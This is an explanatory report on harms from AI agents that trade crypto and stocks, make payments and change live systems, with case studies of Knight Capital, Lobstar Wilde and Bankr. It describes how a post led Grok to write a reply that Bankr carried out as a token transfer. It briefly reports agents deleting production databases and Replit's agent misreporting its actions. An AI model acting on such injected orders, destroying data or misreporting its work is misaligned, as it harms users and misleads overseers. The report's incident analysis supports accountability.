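# Documented harm from AI agents that trade, make contracts and deploy code

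## What these agents do today, and what counts as a documented harm

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses which tools to use and acts on the results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much the same way and lists the common types: coding agents, which run commands on a computer; browser agents, which fill in web forms; and wallet agents, which sign transfers of cryptocurrency. Companies and individuals now let agents place trades, buy things and change the computer systems that businesses run on. Some of these users have lost money or data as a result. It is often unclear whether the loss should fall on the person who set the agent to work, the company that sold it, or the company whose servers carried out its commands.

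### How an agent works

In April 2026 Gemini, an American crypto exchange unrelated to Google's Gemini models, began letting customers connect any agent to its trading system. Gemini (2026) suggests, for example, instructing the agent to sell bitcoin once the price reaches $100,000.

The program around the model sends it this instruction and a list of tools, each with a short description. The tools fetch current prices, look up the gap between buying and selling prices, and place orders. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The program runs the tool, gets a price from the exchange (say $98,400) and adds it to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. This repeats until the exchange returns a price of $100,000 and the model outputs an order to sell. The exchange fills the order, the program passes the confirmation to the model, and the loop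 ends.

The model itself produces only text. A program can turn that text into a sale if it has a credential, usually an API token, which is a secret string that lets a program give commands to a service with whatever permissions the service has attached to it. One token may allow its holder only to read prices, while another allows trades, or withdrawals too. The exchange can check that the token is valid, but not that the customer wanted the order. Gemini connected its whole trading interface to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which services offer their tools to language models, so an agent there can do whatever a customer's own software could do.

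Trading algorithms, which follow rules written in advance, have handled orders like that one for decades without a language model. They produce the same trade from the same inputs and settings, and when the trade is wrong, the fault lies in the code, the installation or the data the algorithm received. An agent becomes useful when the instruction is loose, such as "keep my losses small this week", and the model has to pick the steps itself. It may pick different steps tomorrow from the same starting point, so a single rerun of an incident can't establish what caused it, as Wang and colleagues point out.

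An agent also takes in ordinary language, much of it from people other than its user. Web pages, emails and public posts reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's instruction. A stranger can plant text there that the agent mistakes for an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. A false price can lead a trading algorithm into a bad trade, but a price can't carry an instruction to empty the account. However, 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined involved no attacker.

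### Agents that trade

Crypto companies began giving AI agents access to their services in the spring of 2026. Bybit (2026), which describes itself as the world's second-largest crypto exchange by trading volume, launched its connection for agents on April 22, and Gemini announced its own five days later. Trust Wallet released a kit that lets agents carry out transactions on more than 25 blockchains, according to the OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions*. These launches show what agents are allowed to do, but not how many customers use them.

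Robinhood, an American brokerage app for private investors, began letting customers connect outside agents on May 27, both to trade stocks and to spend on a virtual credit card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026). By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents, by the company's count. The Information compared this with 27.7 million customers overall, or roughly one agent account for every 400 customers. A Robinhood vice president told the outlet that some people used the accounts mainly for research, while others pitted agents against each other to see how they did. On the October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said these accounts held more than $250 million, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Tenev also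 said that adoption was accelerating. Every agent account starts empty, so customers chose to put that money in.

Whether a person sees each trade beforehand depends largely on settings. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes trade approvals as on by default and warns customers that an agent may trade without their input on each transaction. On Base, the blockchain network that the exchange Coinbase built, agents can access lending and derivatives applications, but the user must confirm every transaction in a separate window, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

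Professional trading desks are holding back from using agents. The traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in this question, but other reporting points the same way. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the asset manager Acadian, describes AI-driven execution that works alongside human oversight. Banks claim to do more than this, but *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises readers to treat such claims with caution, since the industry has no clear definition of AI adoption and no way to measure the return on it. For now, then, the people who let agents trade their money are mostly private customers experimenting with the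 technology.

### Agents that buy, and agents that make contracts

Shopping by agents is much harder to assess than headlines suggest. The channel with the best public record is x402, a payment standard that Coinbase released in May 2025. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) reported that Coinbase is still working to promote it. A program requests a resource, such as a data file, from a server. The server replies with a price and the code 402, "Payment Required", an old web code that long went unused. The program signs a payment authorisation, and an intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee.

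crypto.news passes on Base's figure of roughly 165 million such payments involving more than 480,000 agents. This sounds like an economy. It mostly isn't one. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, went through 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in all, and asked of each whether the money ever left the control of whoever sent it. To find out, they traced which wallets had received their starting funds from a common source, and which ones later swept their takings back to it. They found that 21.2% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, which could be somebody inflating the count or could be the internal bookkeeping of a company that holds wallets for its users. Only 15% went to a recipient outside any cluster they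 could identify.

At most $20.3 million of the payment value was not provably manufactured, and the researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. Facilitators cover the fees, so a payment costs its sender almost nothing. Ling and colleagues calculate that the entire count could be reproduced for about $356,000 in fees. The "agents" seem to be wallet addresses. The study counted 491,587 paying addresses on Base, and a single operator can control many of them.

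The payer may also not have been an agent at all, because a scheduled script that buys the same file every hour leaves the same trace on the blockchain as a language model that decided to buy it. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of x402 payments across three blockchains. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that (about $154,000 to $1.9 million over some sixteen months) looked like payments by agents. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents with only one job, because they treat an address that always pays the same price as a script.

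None of this includes purchases by card. Robinhood's virtual card for agents lets customers set a spending limit and choose whether to approve purchases by hand (FX News Group, *Robinhood launches Agentic Trading and Agentic Credit Card*). OpenAI and the payments company Stripe also have a standard for completing a purchase inside a chat. Outsiders can't count these purchases because no public ledger records them. Agents may well buy more through these routes than through x402.

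Deals between two agents are still demonstrations. ClawBank, which provides company formation and bank accounts for agents, and Shodai, which makes software for agreements, announced that two incorporated agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract. It was a Ricardian contract, a single agreement meant to work both as legal prose and as executable code. ClawBank's founder says the agents' one goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and they chose to trade a logo. This is the companies' own account, as Unchained reported it.

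### Agents that change live systems

Programmers try out changes on test copies, which are separate from production, the live system and data that customers use. A coding agent typically works from a developer's command line and can use any credentials it finds there. If one of those credentials gives access to the production database, a command the developer meant for a test copy can run on live data. Replit's coding agent had production credentials when it deleted a customer's database, and Anthropic's Claude Code had enough access at DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, to remove the whole production set-up.

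It is hard to say how many coding agents hold this kind of access, because their commands run on servers that only the company and its hosts can see, and outsiders have nothing like a blockchain to audit. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from incidents in which something broke. These incidents can show that companies grant such access and that it can lead to harm, but not how often it does so per agent or per hour of work.

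### The parties, and four questions to ask of them

Several parties are involved in any of these agents. The model developer trained the language model. The agent vendor sells the product built around it, such as a coding tool. The infrastructure provider runs the exchange, servers or wallet service that carries out the agent's commands. The deployer is the person or company that puts the agent to work and gives it access to accounts or systems. If the deployer is a business, the agent may also be able to reach its customers' money or records, and those customers may not know the agent exists.

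One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic is both the model developer and the agent vendor for Claude Code. Robinhood first provided infrastructure for other companies' agents and has since built agents into its own app, but its risk notice still refers to third-party agents that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit".

To sort out any case, it helps to ask who authorised the act, who could have stopped it, who bore the loss and who had to explain it. If an AI agent makes a bad trade on Robinhood, the customer authorised it when opening the agent's account, through a single permission that covers even trades nobody had thought of yet. The customer could also have stopped it by leaving approvals on or disconnecting the agent, though Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can "move quickly, and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The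 customer bears the loss, because under Robinhood's terms they assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", though a court might not uphold every one of those terms.

The fourth question has no good answer here. Robinhood disclaims any duty to audit the agent. Data the customer shared with the AI provider is subject to that provider's terms. The customer is responsible for ensuring the agent works as intended, and can use a feed of its trades to check.

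With x402, the problem starts earlier, at authorisation. The agent signs the payment and the facilitator broadcasts it, with no person reviewing it in between. Owners can register an agent's address as theirs, but Hodge found that most don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do. An investigator with a complete record of the payment may therefore still not know whose agent made it.

### What counts as harm, and how good the evidence is

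The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. OECD's *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange* classes the launch as a hazard because users had warned of cascading sell-offs but nobody had reported one. Trust Wallet's kit got the same label. An AI system wrote both entries, and the OECD does not present them as its official view, but the distinction is sound. A realised harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, such as an emptied wallet, a lost database or a shop knocked offline for an afternoon. Someone who shows that an agent could be tricked into emptying a wallet has found a risk, possibly a grave one, but nobody has lost money yet.

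Some counts use different criteria. Wang and colleagues include demonstrations on commercial products and vendors' own tests, provided that an agent took an action that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. That is sensible for researchers who want to know how agents fail, but it means that not all of the 253 incidents they report had victims.

The best evidence of a realised harm is a finding by a court or regulator, which can demand documents and usually lets the party it blames respond. These findings cover only what the law required the court or regulator to decide, and may leave the technical cause half explained. A company's post-mortem, the report its engineers write after a failure, ranks second. The company has the logs, but it also has a reputation to protect and perhaps a lawsuit to avoid. A victim's account ranks third, above a news report on its own. It is often vivid and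 exact about what disappeared but tends to be weaker on why, because the victim may have no access to the vendor's or the host's records.

This ranking matters in practice. When Wang and colleagues checked their 253 incident records against the most detailed source available, they corrected 76, usually for a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records contradicted their sources outright. Of the 199 incidents that qualified for their study, 29 rested on news reports alone. The agent's own explanation should not be ranked as evidence at all, because agents misreport their actions, as Replit's did. The researchers therefore judged harm by inspecting the state of the system afterwards.

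Most of the agent cases from 2025 and 2026 rest on a post-mortem or a victim's account. Amazon's suit against Perplexity over a buying agent reached a court, but it concerns permission to access Amazon's online store more than any resulting loss. The fullest formal findings are about older automated systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure, Singapore's courts ruled on trades between two programs in Quoine v B2C2, and a Canadian tribunal decided what Air Canada owed a passenger misinformed by its chatbot.

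These older cases are a good guide to who is responsible for what a machine does, because the parties argued that question before someone with the power to decide it. They are less useful for explaining why a machine acted as it did. An investigator could read Knight's code and work out why it sent the orders. An agent's code contains a loop, a list of tools and a call to a language model, so reading it doesn't explain why the agent took a particular action.

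## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty deployment and 45 minutes of unintended trades

On the morning of August 1, 2012, Knight Capital Americas, a brokerage firm in Jersey City, traded more than 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 small orders from retail investors. It lost over $460 million. The firm was using ordinary trading software, not a language model, and the software ran as its engineers had written and installed it. In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used the firm's code history, emails and procedures to reconstruct the failure step by step.

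Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge tested them, but its own figures for the loss are close to the SEC's. The firm announced a $440 million loss the day after the trades (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*) and later reported about $457.6 million before tax in its 2012 annual report (Knight Capital Group, *Form 10-K*).

### How the failure happened

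Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares at posted prices, and it handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. A Knight router called SMARS split incoming "parent" orders into "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other venues. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten child orders of 100 shares each and then stop.

Power Peg, an old function in the router, added up the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the total matched the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for something else, and Power Peg no longer detected when an order was full. Knight didn't retest the function because it was no longer in use, so nobody noticed the fault.

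Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for retail orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. To mark qualifying orders, the engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. As a result, the flag marked orders for the new programme on seven servers but still switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

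The first signs came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven of them reached a group of Knight employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the employees generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent out child orders without a working count of the shares already filled to stop it. In the example above, it would have bought the 1,000 shares and kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

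Knight's technology staff then tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the flag to start Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 for each customer order. (The SEC (2013) described the 4 million as orders in its press release, but as executions in its order against Knight.) Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it hadn't meant to buy. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

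Knight took the loss when it closed these positions. It had traded so heavily that it moved prices against itself. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. It then sold the shares it had bought at inflated prices for less than it had paid. Popper put the cost at about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

### What the market access rule requires

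The SEC already had a rule for this kind of accident. Only certain firms can trade directly on an exchange, each under its own identifier. By 2010 some brokers were letting customers, such as hedge funds, send orders under the broker's identifier without the broker checking them first, which traders called "naked" access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that introduced the rule, gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's accident happened 21 months after the SEC published this example, and its router ran for more than twenty times as long.

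The rule, numbered 15c3-5, applies to any broker or dealer that has market access or gives it to someone else. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out what such a firm must have:

- limits, set in advance, on how much credit or capital each customer and the firm as a whole can use, with automatic rejection of any order that would exceed them;
- checks that reject orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders;
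- checks that orders comply with securities law before they go out, restrictions on who can use the trading systems, and immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff;
- a written description of all these controls, a review at least once a year, and an annual certification by the chief executive.

The broker must also keep the controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot rely on a customer's promise to be careful, which the SEC understood some brokers had been doing.

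Knight broke this rule by lacking adequate controls, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone had intended the trades. The SEC dated the start of the violation to no later than July 14, 2011, more than a year before the loss. If the technician had remembered the eighth server, Knight would still have been in breach, though probably nobody would have found out. Because the rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", a broker with sound controls can suffer a large trading loss without breaking it.

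The SEC called the violations "willful", and explained in a footnote that in securities law this means only that a person knows what they are doing, even if they don't know they are breaking a rule. Knight met that standard because it knew it was running a router with the controls it had. The SEC took the same approach to Knight's sales of shares it didn't own. The rules required Knight to mark these sales as short and to arrange to borrow the shares first. Knight did neither because it didn't know it was making the sales, but the SEC still charged it.

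### The controls Knight lacked

Knight had checks in the systems that orders passed through before they reached SMARS. What it lacked was mostly at the last step before the market, and in its procedures for changing code and handling emergencies. The SEC found these gaps:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check could have shown within moments that far more shares were going out than customers had asked for.
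- It had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router behaved abnormally.
- It had no capital limit for the whole firm that would block new orders automatically. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading.
- Its main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening and couldn't quickly tell where they came from.
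- It had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS, and none for retesting old code after a change.
- It gave its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had looked for gaps like these before. When the rule took effect, its compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk at Knight accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The next March, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC attributed this wording to a drafting error that nobody had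 noticed.

Some of the missing controls would have taken very little effort. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. That is easy to say after any accident, and a firm with thousands of procedures can't foresee which one will matter. The missing capital limit is harder to excuse, because the rule explicitly required one and it would have worked even if nobody foresaw the cause.

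### Who paid, and what became of Knight

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. The share price fell 32% on the day of the failure and another 63% the day after, to $2.58. Within a week a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million. They included the private equity firm Blackstone, the online broker TD Ameritrade and Getco, a rival market maker, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*. In return they received preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*. The deal gave them about 73% of the company. Some of the old shareholders sued, alleging that Knight had hidden the risks or that its directors had failed to oversee its safeguards.

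Knight merged with Getco in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. Virtu Financial, another trading firm, bought KCG four years later for about $1.4 billion, according to Mondo Visione's *Virtu Financial Completes Acquisition Of KCG Holdings* (2017).

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, under 3% of what the firm had already lost. It also censured Knight and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule, so the precedent probably mattered more than the money. Knight said that none of its customers had been hurt. Some other people trading the same stocks that morning got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. The whole penalty went to the US Treasury, and the SEC's order gave nothing to those who got worse prices.

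### Is a fixed program a precedent for an AI agent?

A company whose AI agent had lost money could argue that Knight's case doesn't apply to it because an agent is less predictable than Knight's software. Power Peg's fault was the same every time it ran, so a single test in 2005 could have revealed it. An agent can pass a test one day and choose a different step the next. Foster, Sherman and other members of Congress wrote to the SEC about brokers that let customers connect AI agents, warning that people may struggle to predict, repeat or check what these systems produce (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

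A language model's unpredictability makes the cause of a loss much harder to find, but a broker's duty under the market access rule doesn't depend on the cause. The SEC adopted the rule with computer malfunctions, human error and malicious acts in mind, and it prescribed the same limits for all of them. A functioning capital limit would have stopped Power Peg even if everybody at Knight had forgotten that Power Peg existed. It would also stop a language model that kept buying in the same way, because the limit applies to the orders and sits outside the program that writes them. If anything, unpredictability makes such limits more important, since testing the program beforehand proves less.

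Whoever has market access has the same duty when an AI agent places the orders. FINRA's *Market Access*, a guide from the body that oversees American brokers, repeats the SEC's position that the broker is "legally responsible for all trading activity" under its identifier. Robinhood disclaims any supervision of its customers' agents, which may affect what it owes those customers but can't remove its duty to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker also can't pass that duty to the company that sells the agent, because the rule lets brokers delegate only certain legal checks, and only to a customer that is itself a registered broker.

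However, the duty may fall on a firm the customer has never heard of. Retail brokers often send customers' orders to a market maker, as TD Ameritrade did with Knight, and the orders may then reach the exchange under the market maker's identifier. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's obligations. For market access, at least, the rule's text suggests it doesn't.

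Protection for the customer carries over much less well. Knight's orders were plainly wrong, because customers had asked for a certain number of shares and the router traded far more. If a customer tells an agent to "keep my losses small this week", there is no number to compare the orders with. Suppose the agent reacts to a false rumour by selling everything in the account at the market price, then buys it all back the next day for more. Each order is a normal size at a normal price, and the account can cover it. A broker could have every control that Knight lacked and still let these orders through. The SEC wrote the rule to protect brokers' finances and the stability of the market, which one customer's losses do not threaten.

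The incentives also differ. Knight was trading with its own capital when SMARS malfunctioned, so the firm required to install limits was also the firm that lost the money. When an agent on Robinhood trades badly within its limits, the customer loses the money and the broker loses little.

Knight had also written the software, deployed it and held the market access, so the SEC did not have to divide responsibility between a model developer, an agent vendor, a deployer and a broker. The market access rule places duties only on the broker and covers only securities, such as shares, options and bonds. An agent that sends cryptocurrency from a wallet therefore doesn't face the checks the rule requires, unless its deployer or the wallet provider chooses to build similar ones.

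## Lobstar Wilde and Bankr, 2025–2026: agents that sent away crypto holdings

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Within days the agent, which had not been attacked, sent about 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. On May 4, 2026, an attacker got Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, to write a public reply that the trading service Bankr carried out as an order to send away 3 billion tokens. Neither wallet had a working limit on the size of a transfer.

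### Why Lobstar Wilde sent everything

Pash had been head of AI at Cline, which makes a coding agent. He built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents, and gave it web search, access to trading protocols and its own X account. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent was supposed to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. Pash told it to make no mistakes, but he advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and desires and to avoid telling it what not to do.

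Strangers soon created a token named LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and a share of the trading fees. When somebody on X begged for money, the agent typically bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent that person the tokens and posted a mocking comment. On Sunday, February 22, a user asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent all its LOBSTAR.

News accounts disagree about why the transfer happened. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes it to a misreading of the user's request. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reports an X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and misread a raw number from the software it was using. Pash, who blogs as pashpashpash, gives an explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that involves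 neither error.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's information in two main places. One is the running conversation, which the model receives each time it chooses a step. The other is a set of files on disk, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. When the conversation grows too long, OpenClaw first prompts the model to save anything important to disk and then condenses the older messages into a summary. As Pash tells it, the failure went like this:

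1. The agent produced a tool call whose name was longer than 200 characters, the most that the company serving the model would accept. The faulty message stayed in the conversation, so the company's servers rejected every request that followed. By the time Pash looked, the agent had done nothing for over six hours.
2. Pash tried to condense the conversation by hand. That also requires a working call to the model, so it failed with the same error. The step that saves information to disk never ran, because OpenClaw starts it only when a conversation approaches its maximum length.
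3. Pash opened a new session. OpenClaw loaded the files describing the agent's personality and tools, but none of them mentioned the gift of 5% of the LOBSTAR supply. The agent had never written it down.
4. Pash told the agent to read its old conversations and bring itself up to date. From these it picked up the pattern of buying tokens and giving them to beggars, but not what the wallet contained.
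5. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR for the man with the uncle, and checked the balance only afterwards. It took the 52 million tokens it found there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

Pash's explanation is the most convincing one available, because he had the logs and it accounts for why the agent sent exactly what the wallet held. A misplaced decimal point would have produced that number only by coincidence. His explanation still has a gap, because he writes that the knowledge of the gift survived only in a session that would no longer load, but also that the agent read that session's transcripts. The model may therefore have had the information and failed to use it. The agent's own explanation doesn't resolve this, and it misstates the request. The agent posted that it had tried to send a beggar $4, but the request was for 4 SOL.

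Pash blames the loss on "a two-hundred-character limit on a tool name". That triggered the loss, but a crashed session can empty a wallet only if transfers from it are uncapped. The agent's earlier gifts had been worth a few hundred dollars each, so a cap of $500 per transfer would have allowed them and blocked this one, much as a capital limit would have stopped Knight's router.

### $441,000 on paper and $40,000 in cash

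HodlFM (2026) valued the tokens at $441,788 at the time of the transfer. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* valued them at $250,000 then and over $420,000 later. The lower figure is probably right for the transfer. The agent sent about 5% of all LOBSTAR, so a value of $441,788 implies that the full supply was worth nearly $9 million. HodlFM reports that the total went above $8 million only after the price had crashed and recovered. The agent's post about the mistake, which ForkLog quotes, also mentions "a quarter million dollars".

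The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, or 16% of the lower valuation and 9% of the higher one.

The gap exists because the token traded thinly. Paper value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which may come from a trade of a few dollars. Small tokens often trade against a pool that holds some of the token and some money, and a formula sets the price. In the most common design, the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the amount of money must stay the same after each trade, ignoring fees.

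Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $50,000. The price is half a cent, so 52 million tokens are worth $260,000 on paper. The pool keeps the product of its two amounts constant, at 500 billion. If the owner sells all 52 million tokens into the pool, the pool then holds 62 million tokens, and its money must fall to 500 billion divided by 62 million, or about $8,100. The seller receives about $41,900, and could not have received more than the pool's $50,000 however many tokens they sold.

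These figures are invented, and other people were also trading during the real sale, but the outcome was much the same. The sale drove the total value of all LOBSTAR down to around $600,000, according to HodlFM. Then the story spread and many traders bought the token. Within 24 hours its total value reached about $13 million, with about $42 million traded. SolanaFloor calculated that the tokens sold for $40,000 would by then have been worth almost $550,000.

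The $40,000 is a better estimate of Pash's loss than the headline figures, because his agent couldn't have sold the tokens at the quoted price either. Even $40,000 may be too high, since all but about $300 worth of the tokens had been a gift from strangers, and the attention brought in more trading fees. By Pash's count, the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day, six times what he had put in. Some traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt. It did work as publicity, but an engineer who builds agents for a living has little to gain from inventing such an embarrassing bug. People who sold LOBSTAR during the crash have a clearer grievance, because they got a fraction of what they could have had minutes earlier, and none of the headline figures include their losses.

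### How a reply from Grok became an order to Bankr

Grok acquired a crypto wallet almost by accident. On March 7, 2025, a user asked it to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched the token through Bankr, as Peaster (2025) recounts in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*. Bankr lets people trade by writing to its bot in ordinary language, and it automatically opens a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account got one. Bankr treated Grok as the token's creator, so fees from DRB trading went into that wallet. Within three days, all DRB tokens together were worth $38 million. According to Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, no one at xAI, Grok's developer, administered the wallet.

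Bankr's bot reads posts on X that are addressed to it and acts on the wallet belonging to the account that wrote the post. This is a reasonable, if rather loose, way to identify a human user, because normally only the owner can post from an account. But Grok routinely writes public replies to strangers, and what it writes depends on what they ask.

The attacker used this on May 4 with a post that led Grok to reply with text Bankr's software could read as a payment instruction. Because the reply came from Grok's account, it passed the only relevant check. Bankr's bot then signed a transfer of 3 billion DRB to the attacker and broadcast it to the Base network.

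Bankr accepted Grok's name on a post as a credential, and anyone on X could get Grok to write a post. Nobody stole a key or broke into an account. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) places the weakness in the handoff between the two systems. That seems right, since each was doing more or less what it was built to do. Grok replied to a member of the public, and Bankr filled an order from the account that controlled the wallet.

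Bankr had built the handoff, though, and knew about the danger. On the same day in 2025 that Grok named DRB, another user manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ETH (the Ethereum blockchain's currency) in trading fees, worth less than $10,000. Bankr then made its bot ignore Grok. ForkLog reported that Bankr's developer said at the time that Grok had not been designed to look after a wallet responsibly. The wallet kept collecting fees and had taken in at least another $600,000 by the time Peaster wrote. Bankr later rewrote its agent from scratch, and the new version did not include the block on Grok.

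Knight made a similar mistake in 2005, when its engineers moved a piece of code and didn't retest the function that relied on it. Knight had already stopped using that function, but Bankr lost a safeguard that it had added after a theft, and the wallet protected by that safeguard had since become far more valuable.

### What came back, and whose money it was

Reported values for the 3 billion DRB range from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives about $174,000 at the time of transfer. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them, and deleted the X profile within minutes.

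Bankr said that about 80% of the funds came back. The rest was worth around $35,000 by BeInCrypto's valuation. Some reports described it as an informal bug bounty, a reward companies pay for finding flaws in their software. The DRB Task Force, a group connected with the token, called the whole incident theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended on the attacker being careless about his identity.

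It is also unclear who the victim was. In BeInCrypto's report, Bankr says that it holds no keys to the wallet and that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the money. On that view, the tokens belonged, if to anyone, to xAI, which had never asked for them. According to Base's documentation, Bankr stores and manages the keys to the wallets it offers for agents, though the two statements may concern different products. In practice, nobody treated xAI as the owner. The funds went back to Bankr, and its founder proposed to discuss the missing 20% with the DRB community.

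Bankr then put a stricter block on Grok's account. It also pointed customers to settings that limit what an API token can do, restrict the internet addresses it works from, or stop the bot from acting on replies on X. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, and a switch that pauses all transfers. The May 4 transfer was almost 350 times the per-transaction limit. An attacker could still take $500 a day under these limits until the owner noticed. A list of approved recipients would be stricter, but Bankr leaves that setting off by default.

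### Fourteen more wallets

On May 20, just over two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 user wallets on Bankr, and the company halted all transactions while it investigated, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. The blockchain security firm SlowMist records a loss of $440,000, an average of about $31,000 per wallet. Bankr promised to reimburse the users in full from its treasury.

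SlowMist classes the attack as social engineering and attributes it to prompt injection in the link between Grok and Bankr's bot. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how the link worked. A reply from Grok's account could move money out of Grok's wallet, but it is not obvious how it could open 14 other people's wallets. Bankr had also said after May 4 that it was blocking Grok again. SlowMist may have treated two incidents as one, or the attacker may have found another way in. The customers' losses are well documented, and Bankr accepted that it should reimburse them, but it is much less certain that an AI agent caused the losses.

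Bankr's promise to reimburse users is still unusual among these cases, because it moves the loss from the users to the company that ran the service. Bankr made the promise voluntarily. Without it, what users could have claimed would depend on the contract terms and liability law covered in a later section.

### AIXBT: a tricked agent or a breached dashboard?

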